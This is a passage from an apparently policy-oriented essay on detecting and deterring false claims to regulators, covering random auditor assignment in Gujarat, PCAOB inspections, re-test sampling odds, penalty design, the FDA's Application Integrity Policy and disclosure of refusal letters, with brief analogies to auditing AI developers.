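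Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as legal. Better auditors alone cannot explain the change, since some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly under the new rules.

Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

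This evidence is unusually strong because the researchers assigned plants at random, checked the reports against separate measurements and looked at the pollution itself as well as the paperwork. But the main reforms began together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them a regulator should copy. The back-checks may have had the most effect, because auditors knew that someone might check their work, or it may have been enough that the factory no longer controlled the fee. The bonus began a year after the rest, but comparing the two years doesn't isolate its effect, because by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks really happened.

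A government that assigns auditors at random but leaves out back-checks, which repeat some of the auditors' measurements, would be guessing that random assignment works on its own. So would anyone who designs a market for AI auditors that way. Repeating a measurement may also be much harder for an AI system than for emissions from a chimney.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a related experiment in Gujarat by the same researchers, which worked less well. They had the state inspect some plants more often and choose the extra visits at random, but compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's staff had already been aiming their visits at the plants they suspected most, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that inspections aimed at likely offenders would cut pollution about three times as much as the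 same number made at random.

### Inspecting the auditors

US companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their books. Auditors have access that outsiders lack, yet they exposed only about a tenth of the frauds in the study by Dyck and colleagues. One reason is that many auditors don't regard exposing fraud as their job. The head of a large accounting firm described an audit as a check on the accuracy of accounts "based on information that the company itself provides".

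Auditors can also lose business by being honest. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with 14% to 15% of those who did not expose a client's fraud. For large companies in general, the figure was about 5%.

After Enron, the share of detected frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24%. A new auditing standard had given auditors more responsibility for looking for fraud, but they had also just seen Arthur Andersen collapse. It is hard to say which had the greater effect.

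Congress let companies keep paying their own audit firms, but in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect those firms. The board's inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and decide whether the auditor had enough evidence to approve the accounts. They inspect the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. This resembles a back-check, except that the inspectors mostly review the auditor's work rather than repeat it.

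Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, studied the home-country auditors of foreign companies that sell shares in the United States. Some governments, including China's at the time, did not let the board inspect these auditors. Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Those open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulation. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways too, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, but it also suggests that inspection improves auditors' work.

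Inspecting auditors' work has not made audits reliable. In 2023 the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed. It picks many of them because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A deficiency means the auditor collected too little evidence, so the accounts may still be correct.

Secrecy matters here as much as it did at PIP. Employees of KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, some through former board staff the firm had hired. They then reviewed the working papers for those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 over this and over cheating on internal training exams.

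### How much should a regulator re-test?

Nobody can repeat every test in a large application. Suppose a regulator re-tests a random 10% of a company's claims, the company cannot predict which, and every re-test gives the right answer. Each false claim has a 90% chance of going undetected. If there are five false claims, the chance of missing all of them is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the regulator has about a 41% chance of catching at least one.

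If a regulator re-tests 10% of claims and 20 claims are false, it has an 88% chance of catching at least one. A 10% sample is therefore a good way to catch a laboratory that routinely makes up results, but a rather poor way to catch a company that lies only when it has to. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of five false claims, the regulator would need to re-test about 45% of all claims.

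Re-tests are also imperfect in practice. If a re-test detects a false claim only half the time, re-testing 10% of claims has a 23% chance of catching at least one false claim when there are five, and a 64% chance when there are 20.

Catching one false claim can discredit a laboratory's other work. The FDA rejected all of Mid-Link's data after finding copied results in some of its studies, so checking a small sample can put a laboratory's whole business at risk.

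Random sampling also gives every claim the same chance of being checked, however important it is. In an application for a heart implant, a mistake about the battery matters more than a mistake about the packaging, but a random check of 10% of the claims has a 90% chance of missing a false claim about the battery. The regulator should therefore re-test the battery claim every time and sample only the others.

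## Which penalties deter false claims?

Even a company that expects a re-test may lie if getting caught would cost it less than the lie brings in. Suppose that the maker of the sepsis monitor can earn an extra $10 million by telling the FDA that the monitor is 98% accurate, and that one such lie in three comes to light. The lie pays if:

gain > chance of being caught × total loss when caught

If a company gains $10 million from a false safety claim and has a one-in-three chance of being caught, the lie is unprofitable on average only if the company loses at least $30 million when caught. It would have to give back the $10 million and pay a penalty of at least $20 million. If a court only took back the profit, the company would keep $10 million two times in three and break even the third time.

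Dyck and colleagues estimated that at most one in three frauds on investors is detected. If only one in ten lies to a safety regulator were detected, a company would have to lose $100 million when caught to face an expected loss of $10 million per lie.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, trace this reasoning back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. Their own formula sets the fine at the harm divided by the chance of detection. If the inaccurate monitor did $20 million of damage and the chance of detection was one in three, the fine would be $60 million. A company that gains more than the harm it causes will go ahead and pay the fine, which may be acceptable for some kinds of pollution. A regulator has little reason to tolerate a profitable lie, so it would want the larger of the two figures.

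Delay weakens any penalty. If the company discounts future losses by 10% a year and expects to be caught after five years, a $30 million loss counts for less than $19 million today. The loss would have to be about $48 million to have the same effect as an immediate loss of $30 million.

A company also cannot lose more than it owns. If the monitor's maker is worth $20 million, raising the fine above that amount adds no deterrence. The regulator would then have to catch half of all lies to deter this lie, even if the fine came without delay.

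Managers who lie may have left with their bonuses before anyone finds out. A fine on the company then costs them nothing directly, though the threat of one can still influence them through their pay. *Vicarious Liability for Managerial Myopia* models how shareholders decide whether to pay a short-sighted manager in stock, which encourages both hard work and false reports. Shareholders who expect fines have a reason to be careful with such pay. This works only if they can see the risk, and those who sell the company before the lie comes out may not care.

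### Fines

Magellan's owners sold the company for $66 million in 2016, while it was hiding a fault in its lead tests. In 2024, Magellan agreed to pay $42 million. If the owners had expected a one-in-three chance of being caught, a $42 million penalty would have deterred them only if they stood to gain less than $14 million from the lie. Discounting the penalty at 10% a year for the eight-year delay lowers that threshold to about $6.5 million, or a tenth of the sale price.

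It is hard to say how much of Magellan's sale price depended on the lie, because most of its tests were probably accurate and an honest Magellan would still have been worth a good deal. But the penalty fell on a company that the sellers no longer owned. A careful buyer can shift some of that cost back to the sellers who profited, either by investigating before the sale or by making them promise to cover hidden liabilities.

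Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, make a similar objection to punishing companies through extra damages. These damages often do not increase the punishment of the guilty employees, and shareholders and customers bear them instead. The two cardiologists who objected to Guidant's plea deal said much the same about Boston Scientific's shareholders.

### Falling shares and lost customers

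A company caught lying may lose far more in market value than it pays in legal penalties. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that US authorities pursued for misstating their finances between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the companies lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out.

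Part of that fall corrected a share price that the false accounts had inflated. Karpoff and colleagues subtracted their estimate of this correction, along with all fines and legal settlements, and attributed the rest to lost reputation, meaning that customers would buy less and that lenders and suppliers would demand better terms. Lost reputation made up two-thirds of the fall and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties.

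For every dollar by which it had inflated its value, a company that was caught lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation, or about $4.08 in all with rounding. At a one-in-three chance of detection, the expected loss is $1.36 per dollar gained, so the fraud would have lost money on average. Without the reputational loss, the expected loss would have been only 45 cents, and the fraud would have been profitable.

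Karpoff and colleagues calculated the reputation loss by subtracting the losses they could measure from the total, so it may include other costs. Even when they assumed a correction 50% larger, the reputation loss was still more than five times the legal penalties. Their sample contains only companies that were caught, and their per-dollar figures are based on all the companies' losses added together, which gives large companies more weight.

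These companies had deceived investors, who could respond by selling their shares. People harmed by a company they don't do business with can't respond this way. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) tested this difference in Britain. Financial regulators there usually announced nothing at the time until they had finished a case and set the fine, so the paper could measure the market's reaction to a single piece of news. Reputational losses averaged nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors, but share prices did not react when it had hurt outsiders, as money laundering does.

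Regulators should impose much larger penalties when the victims are outsiders, according to a VoxEU column. This matters for AI because a false claim that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon would mostly endanger people who never bought the model.

Customers also need an alternative before they can penalise a company by leaving. von Meyerinck, Pursiainen and Schmid (2024), in *Competition and the Reputational Costs of Litigation*, used mobile phone locations to count visits to 25,155 shops, restaurants and other outlets whose owners faced one of 29 shareholder lawsuits. They compared these with outlets in the same industry and postal area. Visits fell by about 4% in the months after a lawsuit, and by more where competition was stronger. They detected no fall where an outlet had only one competitor.

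The same pattern appeared in the accounts of a much larger group of companies, covering about 3,400 lawsuits since 1996. Revenue fell by 7% to 8% in the year after a lawsuit, and by more in competitive industries. Switching restaurants is much easier than switching a hospital's monitors or the AI model behind a company's software, so these results may overstate how much customers would punish a device maker or an AI developer. Karpoff and colleagues found that companies with research spending tended to suffer larger reputation losses, which suggests the results could instead understate the punishment, but they did not test whether the number of rivals affected those losses. It would be unwise to assume that a company with few rivals will lose several times its fine.

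### Penalties for executives

Penalties on executives still apply after they leave the company or sell it. Coffee (2022) argues in *Crime and the Corporation* that corporate penalties deter senior managers least, although these managers are best placed to monitor and change the company's behaviour. Prison can also deter people who could never pay for the harm they might cause. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an employer can threaten an employee only with financial penalties, so the threat of jail may be useful even when the company can pay the full fine.

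US food and drug law goes unusually far in holding executives personally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, even though he had delegated the cleaning to others. Under the Park doctrine, prosecutors can convict a company officer of a misdemeanour without proving that he took part in the violation or intended it. They must show that he had the authority to prevent or correct it and failed to do so. An officer can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

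The responsible corporate officer doctrine also covers misbranded medical devices, and a misdemeanour can bring up to a year in prison. Executives have a reason to ask about bad news because ignorance is no defence. But John Park, the executive convicted in the leading case, was fined only $250. Prosecutors also normally have five years to bring charges, so an executive may escape prosecution if the violation stays hidden for longer.

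Magellan's former chief executive pleaded guilty to a felony, so prosecutors did not need the doctrine to convict her. Her $10,000 fine was about 0.5% of the bonus she received when the company was sold. The conviction and a year of home detention probably hurt her much more than the fine, but anyone tempted by a similar bonus will have noticed that she did not go to prison.

Bars on serving as a director or officer close off part of an executive's career and protect future investors. The SEC can ask a court for one after a securities fraud, as it did with Elizabeth Holmes. These bars usually apply only to companies that report to the SEC, so a barred executive may still run a private start-up. The FDA said in its 1991 policy on dishonest applicants that it had no express power to ban them. Congress gave it that power over the drug industry in 1992, but the power does not cover medical devices.

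Requiring managers to repay bonuses directly targets their personal gain. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the SEC recover a year of bonuses and stock profits from the chief executive and finance chief if misconduct forces a public company to correct its accounts. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2022, listed companies must also recover excess incentive pay from the three years before such a correction, even from executives who did nothing wrong. Because both rules depend on a correction to the accounts, they usually let an executive keep a bonus earned by misleading a safety regulator if the company's revenue figures were right.

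### Stopping review

The FDA can also penalize a dishonest applicant by refusing to review its next application. It adopted this approach, now known as the Application Integrity Policy, after the generic drug scandal of the 1980s, in which four FDA employees took illegal payments from drug makers. Every company that made such payments had also submitted fraudulent data, and when investigators found fraud in one application, they usually found more in others. The FDA concluded that it could not limit its checks to applications where it already had evidence of fraud.

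If wrongdoing raises a significant question about the reliability of a company's data, the FDA generally stops its scientific review until it has checked the data. To restore confidence, the company must cooperate with investigators and take anyone who may have been involved off FDA-regulated work. It must also hire outside consultants to look for further wrongdoing, who report to the FDA and the company at the same time. The chief executive or another top official signs a plan to prevent a repeat, and FDA inspectors return to check whether the company has carried it out.

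The company ordinarily has to withdraw an application that contains a fraudulent result and submit a new one, rather than just replacing the result with a better one. A top official must certify that the new application is true.

The FDA has also used the policy against device makers. Gibbs, a lawyer who advised such companies, counted nine of them on the agency's list in September 2005, far more than the number of drug makers, and reported that no device company had got off the list in less than a year (*What You Don't Know about AIP Can Hurt You*, 2005). According to the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List*, Diagnostic Products Corporation was on it for about 18 months and PLUS Orthopedics for nearly three and a half years.

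A delay like that can cost a company more than a fine. If the maker of the sepsis monitor expected its next model to earn $2 million a month, 18 months on the list would cost it $36 million. The FDA would not have to prove intent, and the loss would begin at once rather than after years in court. But a company with one product on sale and nothing under review would lose much less, unless the agency also withdrew permission for that product.

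Gibbs objected that the FDA usually gave companies no warning and no hearing, and that a few dishonest employees could get a whole company put on the list. He also doubted that the agency had clear legal authority to stop reviewing applications that contained no suspect data. His clients had an obvious interest in a gentler policy, but letting companies reply within a week, as he suggested, would be a small burden on the FDA.

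The FDA seems to have largely stopped adding companies to the list. Its published history of changes goes back to 2003 and shows no additions since October 2011. Six device makers remain on the list, two of them out of business, and neither Guidant nor Magellan appears. The agency may be using less visible tools instead. Gibbs wrote that it could place an unpublished "integrity hold" on a single application and reportedly did so often.

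More recently the FDA has rejected all data from the three Chinese laboratories that copied results. Hogan Lovells' *Device makers must verify third-party lab data, FDA warns* suggests that the integrity policy fits such cases badly, because it assumes that the applicant knew about the false data or was careless, when the laboratory may have deceived the device maker.

Stopping review is also hard when the public needs the product. The policy lets FDA managers continue reviewing important treatments, and the agency gave AIDS drugs as an example. This is sensible for patients, but it makes the policy a weaker deterrent for the companies with the most valuable products.

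### Why harsher penalties can backfire

Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons why the largest possible fine is not the best one in practice. It is best in the simplest model, because the government can then spend less on detection. If one lie in three is discovered, for example, raising the penalty looks cheaper than hiring more inspectors.

Regulators make mistakes, which raises the penalty needed to deter lying. Suppose the FDA investigates honest and dishonest companies equally often, but wrongly clears 20% of the liars it investigates and wrongly punishes 10% of the honest companies. Honesty then protects a company less, and the loss needed to deter the $10 million lie rises from $30 million to about $43 million. If regulators respond by punishing honest errors more harshly, good companies may decide not to apply.

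If a small lie already carries the maximum penalty, a company loses nothing more by telling a larger one to cover it up. Magellan, for example, first kept quiet about a fault and later sent the FDA a misleading timeline. Judges, juries and officials may also avoid imposing a punishment that people consider unfair. Magellan's chief executive avoided prison even though prosecutors had agreed to recommend it.

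Severe penalties can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that runs more tests and reads its complaint files is more likely to create the evidence that convicts it. Hamdani and Klement argue that threatening to destroy a whole business can have this effect in professional firms such as Arthur Andersen.

The usual way to encourage self-reporting is to reduce the penalty for companies that report their own false claims, but the discount has to be large. With a $30 million penalty and a one-in-three chance of detection, staying silent costs a company $10 million on average. A company that reports itself is certain to pay, so the reduced penalty has to be below $10 million, a discount of more than two-thirds. With a discount of only half, the company would pay $15 million and would do better to stay silent.

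A penalty just under $10 million for a company that reports its own lie would deter lying almost as well as before, because the company would still expect to lose about what it gained. The regulator would save the cost of an investigation and might learn of a faulty device before it hurt more patients. Kaplow and Shavell worked out the theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1991).

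US sentencing guidelines reduce fines for companies that report their own crimes, but Arlen (2012) calculates in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* that the reduction is often too small to encourage reporting. Large companies whose managers took part in the crime get the smallest percentage reductions, although outsiders find those crimes especially hard to detect. She cites evidence that crimes at public companies lasted as long after the guidelines took effect as before. That is consistent with her argument, though other changes could have hidden an improvement.

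The Justice Department's Criminal Division offered more in May 2025, when it revised its policy to promise not to prosecute companies that voluntarily disclosed a crime, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, unless there were aggravating circumstances. The companies still had to give up their profits from the crime, so a company that lied could not keep the money by confessing.

It also matters when a company comes forward. Endovascular disclosed its missing reports after employees had written to the FDA, and Magellan came forward after a consultant had allegedly threatened to do so. A full penalty discount in such cases would reward companies for telling the regulator what it was about to learn anyway.

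The FDA's integrity policy does not offer a lighter penalty to companies that report their own fraud. During the 1991 consultation, one commenter warned that a company would have no incentive to report fraud it discovered in its own files if it thought the agency was unlikely to find it. The FDA agreed that the issue was important but left it for a wider policy on penalties.

### Who can punish fraud on the FDA?

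In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that patients cannot sue a company under state law for lying to the FDA to get a device cleared. The patients in the case blamed their injuries on bone screws that surgeons had put in their spines. They accused the maker and its consultant, Buckman, of getting the screws cleared by telling the FDA that the screws were for arm and leg bones when the real market was the spine.

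The Court reasoned that the FDA has its own powers to investigate and punish fraud and needs freedom to decide how to use them. If juries in fifty states could second-guess applications, companies might send the agency far more documents than it wanted, or avoid applying for devices that doctors could also put to unapproved uses. These concerns are reasonable, but patients who think a company deceived the FDA can only ask the agency to act, and it may have too few staff or be reluctant to admit that its reviewers were fooled. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, thought the case would be different if the FDA had already found fraud and moved to take the product off the market.

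*Buckman* does not stop patients from suing over a defective device or a failure to warn, although other rulings limit those suits for devices with premarket approval. It also does not settle whether whistleblowers can use the federal False Claims Act. Some argue that if a lie was material to the FDA's decision, every later bill to Medicare for the device is false, because the device would not otherwise have been on sale. Skadden's *The Nucleus* (2023) describes a mixed reception for this argument in the federal courts, including its rejection in *D'Agostino*.

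### Fewer SEC cases and a reorganized Justice Department

With private suits restricted, deterrence depends heavily on how many cases the authorities bring. The SEC filed 456 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, then the lowest number in at least 20 years (Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen, 2026). It had filed 583 the year before, and more than half of the 456 came before President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 (Foley & Lardner, 2026).

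The SEC also reported a record $17.9 billion in monetary orders for 2025, but Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026) attributes $14.9 billion of that to one old case, the Stanford Ponzi scheme. The agency closed 1,095 matters without bringing a case. Only 10% of its actions concerned companies' reporting, accounting or audits, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

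The fall in the total probably exaggerates the fall in fraud enforcement. In its announcement, reprinted in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC said it was concentrating on fraud, which can take two years or more to investigate. It criticised its previous leaders for bringing 95 cases since 2022 over companies' failure to keep records. If the new approach works, fraud cases should rise in the next year or two. Until then, because deterrence depends on how likely executives think they are to be caught, news of the lowest totals in decades may weaken it.

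The Justice Department had a record year under the False Claims Act, but it also broke up its Consumer Protection Branch, which had been the main office for civil and criminal cases under food and drug law. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026) reports that the branch's staff and work moved mainly to a new branch of the Civil Division and a new health and safety unit in the Criminal Division. The law firm expects local US attorneys to take on more responsibility, though some have little experience with the FDA's rules. The Massachusetts office that prosecuted Magellan has that experience, but prosecutors pursuing a device maker in another state may be handling their first such case.

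## Which disclosure rules make false claims easier to catch?

A lie is much easier to prove if someone outside the company recorded the same events. The FDA caught Mid-Link because it could compare one test report with another. Some disclosure rules create such a record, and others let more people read one that already exists.

### Refusal letters and press releases

When the FDA decides that it cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the problems. For years the agency treated these letters as confidential while the drug remained unapproved, so investors mostly relied on the company's own announcement. FDA staff could read both, and in 2015 Peter Lurie and five colleagues at the agency published a comparison of the two in the medical journal *The BMJ*. According to *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015), they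 examined 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, 48 on new drug applications and 13 on biological products.

Lurie's team split each FDA rejection letter into separate objections and looked for each one in the company's press release. Gaffney (2015) reported in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* that the releases included 93 of the 687 objections, or 14%. In 32 letters, the FDA asked for a new clinical trial on safety or efficacy, and 19 of the matching press releases mentioned it. In seven letters, the FDA noted a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one of the companies told the public.

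According to The BMJ's *The many problems of the research enterprise* (2015), companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters. For another 13, the release matched nothing in the letter, and no company published the letter itself.

The companies mostly withheld information rather than lying, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) reported that what they did announce was typically accurate but incomplete. The 14% figure also gives every objection equal weight, so a company that disclosed the main problem and skipped ten small ones would score badly, but leaving out the deaths is much harder to excuse.

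Companies disclose even less when the FDA turns an application away before reviewing it. In *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) found that applicants had made public only 16 of 103 such refusals and 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for them.

### The FDA publishes its letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, all for drugs it had since approved. That September it added 89 for pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. The agency removes trade secrets and personal details but leaves the company and product names, according to Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026).

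When a regulator publishes its refusal letters, outsiders can check a company's statements against them, as the case of Corcept Therapeutics shows. On December 30, 2025, the FDA refused to approve Corcept's drug for Cushing's syndrome, a hormonal disorder, and the chief executive said the next day that the company was "surprised and disappointed". About a month later the FDA published its letter, in which it said it had raised concerns "on several occasions" and had told Corcept before it applied "to expect significant review issues". Corcept had also announced, correctly, that its main trial met its goal. But Fierce Biotech's *Corcept submitted lead asset for approval despite FDA flagging risk* points out that the FDA had added that the result probably overstated the drug's benefit.

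Corcept's shares had halved after the refusal, and they fell by as much as another 16% after the letter came out. Shareholders sued, and their *Initial Complaint* (2026) cites the letter. Their allegations are unproved, and an executive who had heard warnings could still have been sincerely surprised. But without the letter, the shareholders would have had little to check his statement against.

Companies seem to have become more forthcoming since publication began. In February 2026 Disc Medicine released its own letter when it announced that the FDA had refused its application. Analysts told BioSpace in *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* that announcements now contain more detail, though one had yet to see a formal study. Lurie's comparison would be easy to repeat on the new letters.

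The FDA has followed the policy inconsistently. In April 2026 a law firm acting for an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency to "immediately cease publishing" the letters (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). The FDA stopped posting them that month without an announcement, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). In July it released 14 more and told Fierce Biotech that the pause was over. In October it repeated its commitment to openness in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). By November 12 the releases appeared to have stopped again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

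The FDA's legal authority to publish these letters is also in dispute. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argues that publishing letters on unapproved drugs violates the agency's own regulations (Eglovitch 2026, in *Expert*). The FDA has asked Congress for explicit authority to publish them. A statute would make it harder for officials to start and stop publication as they please.

### The FDA and the SEC compare notes

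The SEC can ask the FDA for its account of events even when the public cannot see that account. In 2004 the agencies exchanged letters that set up named contacts and a central procedure for the FDA to refer misleading statements to the SEC. But the FDA made clear that its employees would not routinely check what companies told investors (Wicks, Livornese and Butler, 2026, *FDA and SEC Compare Notes*).

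On August 31, 2026, the FDA and SEC signed a more formal, three-year memorandum of understanding. It provides for secure ways to send information and standard procedures for requesting it. The SEC may use what it learns from the FDA in reviewing company filings as well as in enforcement cases. The memorandum gives neither agency new enforcement powers, and the FDA still may not share certain trade secrets, including some confidential information about devices. The SEC can also share information with the FDA, so SEC investigators who find a memo about a hidden fault could pass it on.

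In January 2026, the SEC accused two former executives of Spero Therapeutics of misleading investors by repeatedly claiming that an antibiotic had met its goals in a trial, although the FDA had told them otherwise. The two paid $187,500 between them without admitting or denying wrongdoing, according to Fierce Biotech's *Former Spero execs fined by SEC over antibiotic efficacy claims*. The SEC could compare what the FDA had told the executives with what they told investors, so it didn't have to decide whether the antibiotic worked.

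Comparing what a company tells the FDA with what it tells investors catches conflicting accounts, but it misses a lie told to both.

### Reporting faults after the sale

A device maker normally has 30 calendar days to report a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction to the FDA, but only five working days if the danger calls for urgent action. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. Each report should give the date the company learned of the event, so anyone can work out whether the report was late.

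Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, examined the timing of reports from September 2019 to the end of 2022. The reports covered 13,587 deaths, about 1.55 million injuries and about 2.87 million malfunctions, according to Physician's Weekly (2025). Nearly 30% were late or lacked the necessary dates, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. More than 400,000 arrived over six months after the company had learned of the event. The total in the journal's press release, *Over 1.2 million medical device side-effect reports not submitted within legal timeframe* (2025), probably includes the undated reports.

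Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8% of the late reports, according to TechTarget's *Medical device report delays raise safety concerns*. An inspector could start with those manufacturers. Lateness alone doesn't show an intent to deceive, since a badly run complaints office can also miss deadlines.

The study could measure only reports that eventually arrived, so it would have missed the 2,628 that Endovascular never filed. Manufacturers supply more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, which leaves few independent records to compare with theirs. An editorial published with the study called for active monitoring using routine health care data, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025). For example, hospital records of implant replacements could reveal a fault that the manufacturer had not reported.

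For about two decades, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme let selected manufacturers send periodic summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. The agency left these out of MAUDE, its public database, and kept them in a separate one that the public could not see. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the separate database since 2016. In 2016, it received reports of nearly 10,000 surgical stapler malfunctions, while MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions. A surgeon who searched MAUDE would have thought that staplers rarely failed, even though the manufacturers had followed the rules.

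The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published the old data. Grouping thousands of similar reports can save reviewers time, but the agency could have published the totals all along.

### Registering trials in advance

Suppose the sepsis monitor's maker runs twenty trials and submits only the best. If it had to enter each trial and the outcome it planned to measure in a public registry before starting, anyone could see that nineteen were missing. They could also see if the company had switched to a more flattering outcome after looking at the results. US law has required registration of many drug and device trials since 2007.

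The FDA's drug files worked as a registry of this kind long before that, because companies tell the agency which studies they plan to rely on before running them, as *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database* explains. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues used the files to check the published evidence on antidepressants in *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The FDA had judged 38 of 74 studies positive, and journals had published 37 of those. Of the other 36, researchers had left 22 unpublished and written up 11 as though they were positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the studies had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

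Registration may also change what researchers report. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large US government-funded trials of heart disease treatments. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register these trials, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, only 2 of 25 did. Part of the drop may have come from better ordinary care, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an advantage.

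Many companies and researchers still ignore the duty to report trial results. *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017* found that results had been posted for only 41% of completed trials. A registry at least lets outsiders see which results are missing. A bigger weakness is that a company can test informally first and register only when it expects to succeed. Testing privately is difficult when it requires hundreds of hospital patients, but a software company can do it overnight.

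### Making the chief executive sign

Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its quarterly and annual reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can face up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the violation is wilful. Certification makes it harder for executives to blame someone else and gives them a reason to question their subordinates closely, though it gives investigators no new data.

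Evidence on the effect of sworn certification is mixed. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to certify their accounts under oath. Utpal Bhattacharya and colleagues (2007) found no clear reaction in share prices, while Hsihui Chang and colleagues (2006) found that prices rose for companies that certified. Neither study measured fraud, and the Enron and WorldCom scandals were changing companies' behaviour at the same time.

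The accounting fraud at HealthSouth, a hospital company, suggests that requiring executives to sign the accounts might help by unsettling those who know the accounts are false. The finance chief, Weston Smith, initially refused to sign in August 2002 but gave in, then went to the authorities the following March. His boss, Richard Scrushy, became the first chief executive charged under the certification rule, but a jury acquitted him in 2005.

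Device applicants already sign a truthfulness statement, but only when they submit the file. Magellan learned of the LeadCare Ultra's fault while the FDA was reviewing the device, so the statement could have been true when the company signed it. The FDA could close this gap by asking applicants to sign again just before it decides.

### Secrets, boilerplate and unread reports

Companies object that disclosure gives their trade secrets to competitors. This is a good reason to hide a manufacturing recipe, but not a higher death rate. Redaction does take staff time. According to Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb said the agency had not published refusal letters because it lacked people to redact them, not because the industry objected. The April petitioner also wanted companies to have advance notice and a chance to suggest redactions, which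 seems reasonable as long as they must reply within a few days.

Small companies have more to lose from disclosure, because one critical letter about their only product can drive investors away, as a consultant told PharmaVoice. But their investors also most need to know what the FDA thinks.

Some details are dangerous to publish. A full account of how an AI model helped with a weapon could teach a reader to repeat the process, which is one reason developers may redact the safety frameworks they publish. The developer can publish the overall result and show the details only to people the government has cleared to read them.

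Disclosure can also produce longer but less informative documents. A company that fears a lawsuit may list every imaginable risk, including some that have already happened. Debevoise warns its clients not to describe those as hypothetical. The FDA may also become more guarded. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace he expects both companies and the agency to write differently once they know the public will read the letters.

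Few people read most disclosures. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald (2017) found that investors requested the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times around the filing date. One determined reader can be enough to catch a false claim, as Hindenburg was with Nikola, but regulators can make this easier by requiring test results in a standard format that a computer can read.

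### Who should see the evidence

Publication works best when outsiders can compare a claim with something they already know. Magellan's customers caught its wrong readings by repeating their own tests, and investors can compare a press release with a refusal letter. But the public is unlikely to spot copied laboratory data, because details such as each guinea pig's weight would stay unpublished in a confidential application.

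A regulator can demand those weights, along with complaint files and calibration logs, and compare them across companies. Reports that go only to the regulator can therefore expose copied data, concealed faults and false accounts of a company's own conduct. But officials may overlook a report, as they did Magellan's in 2015, and no outsider could notice.

Catching a claim that goes further than its evidence may require a vetted reviewer, an outside expert who can study confidential material under agreed conditions. Medtronic allowed this kind of review for Infuse, a product that makes bone grow after spinal surgery, after critics accused researchers with financial ties to the company of playing down the product's harms. In 2011 Medtronic agreed to give Yale University the full data from its trials, including individual patients' results, and Yale commissioned two independent teams to analyse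 them. The teams reported in 2013 that Infuse had little or no advantage over a graft of the patient's own bone, and one concluded that early journal articles had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms.

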